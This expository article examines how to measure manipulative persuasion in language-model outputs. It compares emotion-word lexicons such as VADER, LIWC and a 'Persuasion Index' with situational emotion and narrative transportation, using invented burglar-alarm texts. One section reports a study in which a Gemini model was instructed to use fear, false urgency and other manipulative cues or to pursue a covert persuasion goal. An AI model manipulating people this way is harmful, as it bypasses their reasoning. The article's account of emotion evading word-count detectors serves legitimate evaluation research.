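# Measuring manipulative persuasion in language model outputs beyond emotional word choice

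## Emotional words and emotional situations

Manipulative persuasion is an attempt to change what people believe or do by getting around their reasoning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can produce it, and some of the companies that build them now test for it, including for appeals to fear and guilt. Counting emotional words is the simplest way to detect emotion in a text, but it misses text that frightens people by describing a frightening situation in ordinary words.

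Three short texts, invented here as an illustration, recommend the same monitored burglar alarm. All three end with the line "Fit a monitored alarm." Before that line they differ:

- Text W (emotive words, no scene): "Burglary is a horrible, terrifying crime, and a monitored alarm is a wonderful relief."
- Text S (a scene, plain words): "You get home at six. The back door is open. Your daughter's bag is on the stairs and she does not answer."
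- Text N (neutral facts): "A monitored alarm has sensors on the doors and windows. When one of them opens, a signal goes to a control room, and the staff there phone the household."

Most parents would probably find text S the hardest to read, although text W has nearly all the emotional vocabulary.

Lexical affect is the emotion that a text's individual words carry, as "terrifying" and "wonderful" do in text W. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment*, notes that words can carry emotion through their core meaning or through connotation. Mohammad has built several sentiment lexicons, which pair words with an emotion (or a dimension such as pleasantness) and score how strongly the two are associated. Text S also has some lexical affect, because "home" and "daughter" probably have pleasant connotations for most people. But those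 connotations are the opposite of what the scene makes a reader feel.

Situational affect is the emotion a reader feels because of the events a text describes, whatever words describe them. This is a working term, and the literature has several similar ones. *Emotion Detection from Text* (2012) compares a plain report of passing an exam with the same report preceded by "Hooray!". Both express joy, but a program that searches for "hooray" detects it only in the second. According to *Emotion Detection in Text* (2018), a review, people mostly express emotion by describing a situation that provokes it, such as being laid off or going on a first date, but most detection studies had relied on explicit emotion words. *Retrieving Implicit and Explicit Emotional Events Using Large Language Models* (2024) calls situations described without explicit sentiment words about the topic "implicit emotional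 events".

The closest precedent comes from linguistics. White (2009), in *Media power and the rhetorical potential of the "hard news" report*, distinguishes "inscribed" attitude, which a word states outright, from "invoked" attitude, which the reader infers. "The class rudely talked" inscribes disapproval. "Although the Principal had entered the room, the whole class kept on talking" contains no negative word but invites much the same disapproval. White argues that wording can steer this inference to different degrees. "Although" and "kept on" steer the reader by marking the behaviour as unexpected, whereas a bare statement that the class was talking after the Principal came in leaves the reader freer to interpret it. By the same logic, changing "she does not answer" to "she still does not answer" would steer the reader of text S slightly more without adding an emotional word.

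White also stresses that invoked attitude depends on the reader. Whether "the government has followed the directives of the World Bank" counts as praise or blame depends on one's view of the World Bank. The effect of Text S also depends on the reader, since someone with no children may read it calmly. The parallel is imperfect because White's categories cover approval and disapproval as well as emotion, and because White closely analyzed a *Daily Mail* article but did not measure what its readers felt.

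### Whose emotion

A text can name an emotion, a character in it can have one, and a reader can feel one. Text W names terror and relief, but nobody in it is terrified or relieved. Text S names no emotion, but its character is "you", so the character's fear is hard to tell apart from the reader's. This may be part of why the text works.

A reader's emotions can easily differ from a character's. If a character is upstairs with headphones on, unaware of a stranger in the kitchen, she feels nothing in particular, but the reader is afraid for her. *Reading a Suspenseful Literary Text Activates Brain Areas Related to Social Cognition* describes this as vicarious fear and notes that it arises especially when only the reader knows of the danger. A sad character may leave a reader sad or only sympathetic, and *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* treats those as separate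 responses. Characters can also feel different emotions about the same event. *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction* (2022) found that a model that predicted emotions for each participant strongly outperformed models that gave the whole text one label.

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) distinguishes between the emotion a writer felt, the emotion the writer expressed, the emotion a reader attributes to the writer and the emotion the reader feels in response. Most labelled datasets are meant to record what the writer expressed. A ready-made emotion classifier used to check a language model's output could therefore correctly label text S as expressing no emotion and still give no information about its effect on a parent. Some datasets, such as *EmoBank* (2022), a collection of English sentences, have separate ratings for the writer's emotion and the reader's.

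*The Functional Role of the Periphery in Emotional Language Comprehension* cites research in which readers inferred a character's emotion from actions alone as readily as from explicit emotional information. Gygax, Tapiero and Carruzzo (2007), in *Emotion inferences during reading comprehension*, are more cautious. In the experiments they review, people read short stories and then a sentence that attributed an emotion to the main character. They read the sentence more slowly when the emotion clashed with the story, such as "happy" after a sad event. But they read sentences with "sad", "depressed" and "useless" equally fast, which suggests that they had formed only a vague idea of the character's state. Gygax and colleagues add that a fast reading time may show only that a sentence doesn't conflict with the story, not that the reader had already inferred its content. These findings all concern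 the character's emotion, so they are at best indirect evidence of what readers themselves feel.

*LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on felt emotion. Su and colleagues gave 81 adults at a Beijing university literary excerpts in Chinese, 39 in all, each split into seven short segments. After each segment, the readers rated their response on scales that included valence (how pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (how calm or stirred up). Three language models then rated the same segments in the same order. The models followed the readers' changes from one segment to the next better than a simple predictor that used only a segment's position in the excerpt and the lexicon scores of its words. This held for both valence and arousal, although the arousal advantage was less certain once the analysis allowed for the particular readers in the sample as well as the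 particular texts. The text therefore contained some information about what readers felt that its word scores missed. A better word-based predictor might close part of that gap, since this one only averaged the scores of the words it recognised.

In the same data, a typical reader's valence ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the average of the other readers' ratings, and their arousal ratings at only about 0.27. A measure of "the fear that text S produces" is therefore an average over people who may disagree a lot, particularly about intensity.

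### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses the term to cover both rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The two often occur together. In the paper's example, a fitness coach cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

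Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. Other definitions put more weight on concealment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as often covert. But people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, even though these are usually obvious to the person being pressured. Philosophers haven't settled which account is right.

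Emotional content alone is not enough to identify manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* gives some support for treating it as a sign, since one of its examples is emotional framing that sways people through feeling instead of through the merits of an argument. But feeling is often part of judging the merits. Someone who knows the statistics on house fires and feels nothing about them may be taking the risk less seriously than it deserves. El-Sayed and colleagues agree that good deliberation takes relevant emotional information into account.

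The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives examples that make it hard to equate emotional appeals with manipulation. Graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, or of texting while driving, aren't obviously manipulative even when they give the viewer no new information. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks others to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, and this often works more through feelings than through facts. A definition that counted all of these as manipulation would also include a good deal of ordinary moral argument. Reclassifying emotional appeals as rational doesn't help much either, because it leaves open which of them are manipulative.

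One answer the encyclopedia discusses is that manipulation tries to induce a faulty mental state: a false belief, too much attention to something of little relevance, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. A chatbot might show text S to a parent on a street with four break-ins in the past month, where the alarm would bring help. The fear fits the risk and supports a sensible decision. Or the chatbot might show it to a parent whose neighbourhood has almost no burglary, after learning earlier in the conversation that this parent worries constantly about the daughter. The fear may be equally strong in both cases, but only the parent in the quiet neighbourhood has good reason to complain. Because the words are the same, no score that depends on the text alone could separate the two cases.

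Plain factual wording can be manipulative too. If the control room in text N doesn't exist, text N misrepresents the product and is manipulative by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even though it involves no emotion. The chatbot could also mislead with accurate facts, for instance by leaving out a high rate of false alarms.

### What an evaluation can measure

An evaluation of these texts could record features of the message, such as the number of emotional words or the presence of a scene with a child in danger. It could ask readers how afraid they felt or how likely a burglary now seemed to them. Or it could find out whether they changed their minds about alarms, or bought one. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argues for keeping message features, psychological states and persuasive outcomes strictly apart. (A "manipulation check" is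 an experimenter's test that the materials differ in the intended way. It has nothing to do with manipulation as defined above, and "treatment check" is a clearer name.)

O'Keefe criticizes the practice of defining a message by its effect. Many experimenters, for example, have defined a "strong fear appeal" as a message that arouses a lot of fear. Under that definition, a finding that strong fear appeals persuade shows only that frightened people are easier to persuade. It doesn't identify which features of a message frightened them, so O'Keefe argues that it gives campaign designers no usable advice. An evaluator who wants to flag a model's outputs before anyone reads them has the same problem, because only the outputs' features are available at that stage.

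Lexical affect, as measured with a lexicon, is a feature of the message, whereas situational affect is a response in the reader. The message feature that corresponds to situational affect is the situation described. In text S, a parent comes home to signs of a break-in and can't reach a child. It's safer to describe text S this way than to call it "the frightening text", because that label assumes readers are frightened, which a study of readers is supposed to establish.

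Measuring a reader's emotional response doesn't show whether the message persuaded them either. Fear might lead a reader to buy the alarm, or to stop reading. O'Keefe found that studies of guilt appeals commonly measured how guilty people felt only to confirm that the messages differed, and didn't report whether the people who felt guiltier were more persuaded. Asking readers whether a message is persuasive has the same limitation, because their judgement is also a response. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tests how that judgement is related to actual persuasion, partly with data on fear appeals. The results favoured the view that perceived effectiveness contributes to actual effectiveness, which would make such ratings useful predictors, but they still wouldn't show whether anyone had changed their mind.

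*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the link between message features and outcomes in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. In some conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In others, they gave it a covert goal but no instruction to use such cues. On public policy topics, a second language model acting as judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses with the explicit instruction and in 8.8% without it. Both versions changed more beliefs than a set of static information cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

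Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less belief change, while disparaging an out-group and sowing doubt about a person's surroundings correlated with more. These are only correlations; the model may have appealed to fear more often when a participant was already resisting. In finance and health, the explicit instruction raised some measures of belief change, so what the model is told to do can affect its success. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused those increases.

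## How word-counting tools score emotion

A word-counting tool compares each word of a text with a list and turns the matches into a number. These tools differ mainly in whether listed words have weights, whether neighbouring words can change those weights, and how they adjust for text length.

LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, is the simplest tool described here. It has over 100 built-in dictionaries, each a list of words, word stems and emoticons for one category, such as anger or affiliation. The program counts the matches in each category and divides by the total number of words, so a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive-emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion (LIWC, *How It Works*). One word can count in several categories. "Celebrate" is in both the positive emotion and achievement dictionaries, and every anger word is also a negative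 emotion word. LIWC does not weight the words. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) points out that LIWC would score "exceptional" food and "okay" food equally, because each description has one positive word.

The NRC lexicons, which Mohammad developed at the National Research Council of Canada, include ratings of degree. One of them, NRC-VAD, covers more than 55,000 English terms in its second version and rates each for valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much control the word suggests). A common way to score a text is to average the ratings of its listed words. Unlisted words then don't dilute the score, as they do in LIWC, but words with opposite ratings can cancel out. ANEW, an older and much smaller lexicon, rates pleasantness from 1 to 9, and Hutto and Gilbert quote its values for "betray" (1.68) and "delight" (8.26). If those were the only rated words in a text, the average would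 be 4.97, close to the neutral midpoint of 5, even though both words are strongly emotional.

VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert built for social media posts, uses word weights and some grammar. Ten people rated each of more than 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and abbreviations out of context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Hutto and Gilbert kept the roughly 7,500 items with a non-zero average and reasonable agreement between raters. "Great" has a weight of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9 and "horrible" −2.5.

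Rules then adjust these weights. Hutto and Gilbert wrote variants of 30 tweets that differed only in one feature, such as an exclamation mark, and asked 30 people to rate how strong the sentiment was. A first exclamation mark and an intensifier such as "extremely" each added about 0.29 to the strength, and capital letters added about 0.73. They built these differences into the program. When a sentence contains "but", the program halves the sentiment of everything before it and increases the sentiment of everything after it by half. In their example, "The food here is great, but the service is horrible", the weights without this rule add up to 3.1 − 2.5 = +0.6, which is mildly positive. With the rule, the sum is 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.2, which is probably closer to what a reader would conclude. Finally, the program rescales the total to between −1 and 1, and Hutto and Gilbert treat scores between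 −0.05 and 0.05 as neutral.

VADER checks for negation in the three words before each listed word. Hutto and Gilbert report that this catches nearly 90% of the cases in which a negation reverses the sentiment. It seems to miss their example, "The food here isn't really all that great", because "isn't" is four words before "great". In text S, the crucial word is arguably the "not" in "she does not answer". But a negation rule can only reverse the score of a listed word, and "answer" has no obvious emotional weight.

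VADER works well for its intended purpose. Its scores for tweets correlated at 0.88 with the average of 20 people's ratings, about as closely as an individual rater's did. The raters judged the sentiment of each tweet, not their own reaction to it.

### The Persuasion Index

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines many such word lists into one tool for auditing persuasive text, including text written by language models. Its 55 sub-features are grouped into 15 dimensions, which follow Aristotle's division into appeals to reason, character and emotion. The Sentiment dimension, for example, has nine: VADER's overall score, separate measures of fear, joy, anger and sadness, a measure of intense language, and the three NRC-VAD ratings.

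Where no suitable list existed, Gong and colleagues wrote a short one based on persuasion theory, used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to suggest additions, and screened the suggestions by hand. In a pilot, three annotators rejected 73 of the 108 items that the model had labeled low-confidence, so Gong and colleagues discarded all 108. The finished lists are fixed, and scoring uses no generative model.

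Most sub-features are density scores. If r is the number of matches per 100 tokens (words, roughly), the score is

1 − exp(−0.5r).

A sub-feature scores 0 with no matches, about 0.63 with two matches per 100 tokens, and about 0.98 with eight, after which further matches add little. For rare signals, the index records only whether a match is present. A dimension's score is the mean of its sub-feature scores.

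This example applies the density formula to the three alarm texts, using two made-up word lists that are much shorter than the real ones. The fear list contains "horrible" and "terrifying", and the joy list contains "wonderful" and "relief". Including the shared last line, "Fit a monitored alarm", text W has 18 words, text S has 26 and text N has 33. Text W has two matches on each list, or 11.1 per 100 words, and scores above 0.99 for both fear and joy.

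Text S scores zero for fear because none of its words is on either list. Its content words are "get", "home", "six", "back", "door", "open", "daughter's", "bag", "stairs", "answer", "fit", "monitored" and "alarm", and the rest are function words such as "you", "the" and "not".

Small changes to the lists make a large difference:

| Assumed lists | Text W | Text S | Text N |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four words above | fear 1.00, joy 1.00 | fear 0, joy 0 | fear 0, joy 0 |
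| "Daughter" added to the joy list | fear 1.00, joy 1.00 | fear 0, joy 0.85 | fear 0, joy 0 |
| "Alarm" added to the fear list instead | fear 1.00, joy 1.00 | fear 0.85, joy 0 | fear 0.95, joy 0 |

If the joy list includes "daughter" for its pleasant connotations, the tool scores text S as joyful, with no fear. This is worse than a score of zero, because an evaluator might take a zero to mean the tool found nothing to measure, whereas 0.85 looks like a real finding. If the fear list includes "alarm", text S gets a high fear score only because the word appears in its recommendation to buy a product. Text N mentions the product twice and scores even higher.

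The scores are extreme partly because the texts are short. One match in 26 words is 3.8 per 100, but one match in a 500-word chatbot response is only 0.2 per 100, which gives a score of about 0.10. A stray match like "daughter" would therefore change the longer text's score much less.

The full Sentiment dimension probably wouldn't give text S a zero even with better lists, because three of its nine sub-features come from NRC-VAD, whose 55,000 terms probably include words as common as "home" and "door". A nonzero score doesn't help much, because "home" and "daughter" would probably move the valence score towards pleasant.

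### How well the index works

Gong and colleagues checked the index against human judgment by pairing texts that scored high on a dimension with texts that scored low. A rater who couldn't see the scores chose the text in each pair that showed the quality more strongly. The rater's choice matched the index in 249 of 289 comparisons (86.2%), compared with about 50% expected from guessing. They agreed in all 20 comparisons for Sentiment and 17 of 20 for Engagement, but only 13 of 20 for Specificity, which covers concrete and immediate language.

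This is decent evidence that the dimensions measure what Gong and colleagues defined, although it is easier to rank a high-scoring text against a low-scoring one than to rank two similar texts. The definition of Sentiment is a problem for measuring situational affect. Gong and colleagues define it as the affective intensity of the language, so a careful human judge should also rank text W above text S. Perfect agreement on Sentiment therefore doesn't show how the index would score a frightening scene described in plain words.

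Gong and colleagues also split each word list randomly into halves and scored the same texts with each half. The two halves gave similar average levels for the sub-features (a correlation of 0.90), but their scores for individual texts often differed. For 22 of the 30 sub-features tested, the correlation between the halves was below 0.25. Fear and threat language was among the more stable sub-features, at 0.84, while intense language was at 0.20. Some instability is inevitable, since half a list produces fewer matches and many short texts contain none of the listed words. Still, the results suggest caution about drawing conclusions from one text's score on one sub-feature.

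Gong and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict persuasion. They fitted logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the scores into a probability, to four public datasets of arguments. The accuracy figures below use all 55 sub-features. The coefficients come from a simpler model with one score per dimension. A negative coefficient means that higher scores on that dimension went with less persuasion, holding the other dimensions constant.

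| Dataset | What counts as persuasion | Accuracy | Sentiment coefficient | Engagement coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg1 | Crowd workers find one argument more convincing than another | 77.5% | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| IBM Argument Quality | Annotators rate one argument above another | 59.0% | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum) | The original poster credits a reply with changing their view | 58.5% | −0.03 | −0.02 |
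| Anthropic Persuasion | A participant's agreement rises by more than one point after reading | 53.3% | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The index did best on UKPConvArg1, where people judged which argument was more convincing, and worst on the Anthropic data, the only set with ratings from before and after reading. The published figures imply that only about a third of the Anthropic cases counted as persuasive, so a program that always answered "not persuasive" would have been right about 67% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the index. Gong and colleagues gave the two outcomes equal weight in training, which tends to lower accuracy when one outcome is much more common. GPT-4o, a language model they used for comparison without any training on the task, beat the index on the two datasets of judged arguments but did worse on the two that record a change of view.

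Sentiment had a clear positive coefficient in the two datasets of judged arguments and no detectable relationship with persuasion in the other two. This could mean that emotional wording makes an argument seem better without changing more minds. It's hard to be confident, since the datasets also differ in topic and style, and comparing two arguments on the same topic is probably easier than predicting one person's response.

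### The Engagement dimension

Engagement should be the part of the index most relevant to text S. Gong and colleagues intended it to capture features of a text that trigger narrative transportation, an absorption in a story that combines attention, mental imagery and feeling. Its six sub-features are first-person and collective pronouns ("identification"), direct address ("you"), questions, past tense, imagery (words about seeing, and prompts such as "imagine") and characters, which the index detects by counting personal pronouns.

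Its coefficient was negative in all four datasets, though it was statistically distinguishable from zero only for UKPConvArg1 and IBM. Gong and colleagues suggest that surface markers such as pronouns and rhetorical questions may be weak proxies for audience responses, including transportation, and that the effect of engaging language probably also depends on things outside the text, such as what readers already believe. They don't conclude from the negative coefficients that absorbing texts persuade less.

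Their robustness checks support this explanation. When they removed the whole Engagement dimension from the UKPConvArg1 model, it became slightly worse at separating winning from losing arguments. Removing only the identification sub-feature had almost the same effect, and removing imagery made almost no difference. So on that dataset, Engagement's contribution came mostly from words such as "I" and "we". In an online debate, those words may often mark a personal opinion with no evidence behind it, which would explain why readers found such arguments less convincing. The datasets also consist of arguments, so they may contain few scenes like the one in text S. The negative coefficients are therefore poor evidence about whether stories make a text more or less persuasive.

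### Where word counts go wrong

These tools miss the emotion in text S because the text contains no emotion words, which is a different problem from a list that lacks some. Hutto and Gilbert found that LIWC and several other lexicons wrongly classified many tweets as neutral, presumably because the lexicons lacked slang and emoticons, and VADER's larger list mostly fixed that. A larger list would catch text S only if it included words like "door" and "stairs", and then it would also score a carpentry manual as fearful. Human labelling can miss this kind of emotion too. One annotation scheme for emotional appeals has annotators label emotional content in neutral wording as no appeal.

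Quoted and negated emotions cause the opposite error. "There is no need to feel terrified or helpless" is reassuring, but a plain count would find two fear words in it. VADER's negation rule wouldn't help, since "no" is more than three words before "terrified". Quotations are even harder to score correctly, because a program would have to work out whose emotion it is and whether the writer endorses it. In "The salesman kept calling burglary 'terrifying'", the fear word is the salesman's, and the sentence may well make a reader more suspicious of the alarm.

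Some words have an emotional sense and a neutral one. Hutto and Gilbert's example is "catch", which is negative in a contract and neutral in a fish market. The Persuasion Index has a similar problem because its lists treat "just" as a sign of scarcity, "people" as a possible appeal to national identity and "meanwhile" as a cue for whataboutism (answering a criticism with a counter-accusation), although all three are common in ordinary sentences.

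LIWC relies on longer texts to reduce the effect of ambiguous words. Its example is "mad", which is in the anger dictionary even though someone can be "mad for her". A happy writer will probably use other happy words too, so a few misread words shouldn't matter much in a long text. LIWC's guidance is to treat any text shorter than 25 to 50 words with some scepticism, which applies to the alarm texts. Using longer texts is a reasonable way to limit occasional errors, but it doesn't help when a writer consistently describes frightening events in plain words. A whole story in the style of text S would also score near zero, and its length would make the score look more trustworthy. LIWC's reasoning is also about the writer's state of mind, not the reader's.

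Finally, word counts ignore most of a text's order and context. Compare these two sentences:

- "The burglar left before your daughter got home."
- "Your daughter got home before the burglar left."

The two examples contain the same eight words, but only the second puts the daughter in the house with a burglar. Any method that only counts words gives them the same score. VADER also uses word order, but only to handle features such as negation, intensifiers and the word "but", none of which occur here. In text S, the context is spread over three sentences. An open back door might mean that someone is in the garden, and a bag on the stairs is normal, but both become alarming when a child who should be there doesn't answer. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their index underrepresents meaning that depends on narrative structure or on connections between sentences.

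### Whether concreteness or pronouns can repair them

Since text S is a scene, an obvious fix is to add a measure of how scene-like a text is, which could use concreteness norms. These are average ratings of how directly a word refers to something people can perceive, so "door" should score high and "justice" low. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman published ratings for about 40,000 English words in 2014, and the Persuasion Index uses them in its Specificity dimension.

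Concreteness would probably separate text S, which mentions a door, a bag and stairs, from text W, which uses abstract words such as "crime" and "relief". But text N, which describes how a product works, is also concrete. It mentions sensors, doors, windows and staff with a phone, and is unlikely to frighten anyone. Concreteness might still help find passages to examine more closely. As a general predictor of persuasion, it added almost nothing in the only test of it that Gong and colleagues report. Removing it from the UKPConvArg1 model changed the accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

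Pronoun counts at first do better than the fear list. Text S has "you", "your" and "she" among its 26 words, which gives about 0.98 for direct address and almost 1.00 for characters. The other four sub-features of Engagement are zero (if "monitored" doesn't count as past tense), so the mean is about 0.33. Texts W and N have no direct address, and text W has no personal pronouns. So Engagement ranks text S, the only text with a scene, above text W, which the fear list couldn't do.

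Changing the scene but keeping the same pronouns can leave these scores almost unchanged. Suppose text S instead began: "You get home at six. The back door is locked. Your daughter's bag is on the stairs and she is doing homework." A parent would read this version very differently, but the Engagement score is still 0.33 because the length and pronouns are identical. The concreteness score should be similar, and may be a little higher because homework is more tangible than an answer.

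Combining the two repairs doesn't solve this, because both still work on words one at a time. The two burglar sentences have the same concreteness and the same pronouns. To tell them apart, a program has to represent who is where and the order of events. Gong and colleagues let users replace any of the word lists with a richer detector, such as a trained classifier, and keep the rest of the index. But telling the sentences apart would then depend on the new detector, which would need its own validation.

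### What the tools are good for

Word-counting tools have advantages for an evaluator who mainly wants to know about wording. Anyone can look up which words produced a score and argue about whether they belong on the list, as with "alarm" above. Because the lists and rules are fixed, the same text always gets the same score, so an evaluator can compare this year's model with last year's. The tools are also very fast. Hutto and Gilbert reported in 2014 that VADER could score a collection of texts in a fraction of a second, while some machine-learning methods took hours, including training, to score the same texts.

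A consistent score, such as Text S's zero for fear, isn't necessarily accurate, though. In *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, Hunter and Grant describe a possible tension between the reliability of automated text analysis (whether it gives consistent answers) and its validity (whether it measures the right thing).

This insensitivity to situations is an advantage when an experimenter wants to know whether a situation frightens readers. The experimenter needs two texts with different situations and equally emotional wording, such as the open-door and homework versions of text S. If neither version has emotion words and readers find only one of them frightening, emotional vocabulary can't be the reason. A lexicon is a good tool for checking the wording, a step called the treatment check, and researchers have already used lexicons this way in a study of AI explanations. Gong and colleagues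 recommend their index for this kind of check because it doesn't require human participants.

The index can only confirm that the features it measures stay constant, so the suggestion that it can verify that everything except the intended feature stays strictly constant goes somewhat too far. Its measurements of single texts are also often noisy, and its density formula can hide differences in short texts. In an 18-word message, two fear words and four fear words both give a score that rounds to 1.00, so an experimenter who looked only at the scores would conclude that the wording matched. Comparing the raw counts would avoid that mistake.

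## How absorption in a story changes belief

One scene might change a reader's mind when another doesn't, even if a lexicon scores their wording as equally emotional. The best-developed explanation is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, which Gong and colleagues tried to detect with their Engagement dimension. The psychologist Richard Gerrig proposed the idea in 1993, comparing a reader to a traveller who loses touch with parts of the world at home and returns somewhat changed. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) turned it into a theory that experiments could test.

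### The theory

A transported reader of text S, whose attention, imagery and feelings are all focused on the story, would picture the stairs, worry about the daughter and perhaps stop noticing the room. Green and Brock suggest several ways this state could change beliefs. Transported readers may be less willing or able to counterargue, that is, to think of objections to a message while receiving it. The story may feel more like something they lived through, and direct experience strongly shapes attitudes. They may also grow attached to the characters and so give more weight to the characters' experiences and opinions.

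Green and Brock contrast transportation with "elaboration", or careful thought about a message's arguments. A reader who elaborates on an advertisement for burglar alarms draws on outside knowledge, such as how common burglary is and how far to trust an alarm company. A transported reader concentrates on the story and temporarily sets that knowledge aside. In 2002 Green and Brock developed these ideas into the transportation-imagery model, in which the mental images a story evokes are central to changing beliefs.

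According to the theory, a story can change beliefs without emotional vocabulary or even a stated opinion. It can describe events and leave readers to draw the conclusion, which gives them no explicit claim to dispute.

### Green and Brock's experiments

Three of the four main experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a story Green and Brock adapted from a true account in a bestseller about how people die. In the story, a college student goes to a shopping mall with her little sister, Katie, and a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. Readers then filled in a questionnaire that scored how absorbed they had been, from 15 to 105.

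In a preliminary test with 38 students, Green and Brock compared this story with a version of the same length in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie a fit of giggles. The new version kept much of the original imagery, but readers were less absorbed in it, with an average transportation score of 62, against 74 for the murder story. The difference may not come from the change of event alone, because an account of a stabbing probably also contains more violent words.

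In Experiment 1, 97 students read the murder story and answered questions about beliefs it implied, for example that stabbings are common and that psychiatric patients need supervision when they leave their institution. Green and Brock divided the students at the median transportation score. The more transported half favoured tighter restrictions on patients (95.9 against 87.5, on a scale up to 120) and thought stabbings more frequent (11.4 against 10.3, on a scale up to 16). Both differences were statistically borderline. But when Green and Brock combined the first three experiments (440 participants), the more transported readers' beliefs matched the story more closely on all four measures.

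The result about psychiatric patients shows why this kind of influence might be worrying. The story never argues that these patients are dangerous, and one killing is very weak evidence about how dangerous they are in general.

Green and Brock also wanted to know whether absorbed readers were less critical. The usual method of having people list their thoughts and then counting the objections didn't work here, because readers wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any of the beliefs. So in Experiment 2, with 69 participants, Green and Brock asked readers to go back over the story and circle "false notes", meaning passages that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more transported half circled about 4 on average, and the less transported half about 10.5.

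This fits the idea that absorption suppresses doubt, but there are other explanations. A reader who found the story implausible from the start would probably circle more passages and also be less absorbed. Individual counts ranged from 0 to 48, so a few very critical readers may account for much of the gap. The students also circled passages after they had finished reading, following instructions to look for faults, which isn't quite the same as raising objections while reading.

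To show that transportation changes beliefs, an experimenter has to vary transportation and measure whether beliefs change with it. Green and Brock's first attempts to vary it mostly failed. Asking students to immerse themselves in the story, like an actor preparing for a role, didn't reliably increase transportation. Asking them to look for words too difficult for a fourth-grader (about nine years old) reduced it only slightly, and some of these students said they got caught up in the murder and couldn't do the task.

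Experiment 4 used a less gripping story, "Two Were Left", in which a boy and his dog are starving on an iceberg, neither attacks the other, and a pilot rescues them. Students had to confirm that they understood their instructions. They rated their agreement with beliefs about loyalty and friendship on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Transportation | Story-consistent belief |
|---|---|---|
| Read the story normally | 63.8 | 4.86 |
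| Read it while looking for difficult words | 59.0 | 4.65 |
| Control group, which didn't read it | – | 4.50 |

Normal readers' beliefs were 0.36 points above the control group's, and looking for difficult words reduced that gap by 0.21 points, a bit more than half. This is the best evidence in the paper that transportation has a causal role. But the students who looked for difficult words also remembered slightly less of the story. The difference in beliefs between them and normal readers was no longer statistically significant when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a short recall test (p = 0.10), though it remained significant when they adjusted for a different measure of comprehension (p = 0.04).

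### How large the effects are

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated both how much giving people a story changes their beliefs and how strongly their absorption in the story correlates with what they believe afterwards.

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) reports correlations between exposure to a narrative and responses consistent with it. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of randomized experiments with films, television and radio from 2009 to 2020, reports differences in standard deviations. The table can put both on one scale because a correlation r converts to roughly 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations when the two groups are of equal size.

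| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 (r = 0.17) | 0.32 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 (r = 0.19) | 0.28 |
| Intentions | 0.35 (r = 0.17) | 0.30 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 (r = 0.23) | 0.21 |

Braddock and Dillard's figure for behaviour is the least certain of their results because it draws on only five studies. Both meta-analyses suggest that stories have a modest effect on average. Across all outcomes, Rahmani and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.24 standard deviations compared with no message or an unrelated one. The estimate was 0.32 in laboratory experiments, where people have little choice but to watch, and 0.11 in field experiments, with a confidence interval that included zero. Rahmani and colleagues found no clear sign that journals had favoured positive results.

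Stories may persuade less in text than on film, which matters for language models because most of their output is text. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a small overall effect (r = 0.063, or about 0.13 standard deviations) and no significant effect for printed stories. But *Narrative Transportation*, a review of the field by Green and Appel (2024), cites another meta-analysis, of health stories for African-American women, in which print and audiovisual stories were about equally persuasive.

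A story can also fail to change belief. *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion* (Adornetti, 2023) discusses two experiments in which people who had just watched an *X-Files* episode about a global conspiracy were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies than people who answered the questions before watching. Adornetti objects that nobody measured the two groups' beliefs beforehand, so the groups may have differed from the start. This criticism is fair, but the experiments still don't show that the episode persuaded viewers.

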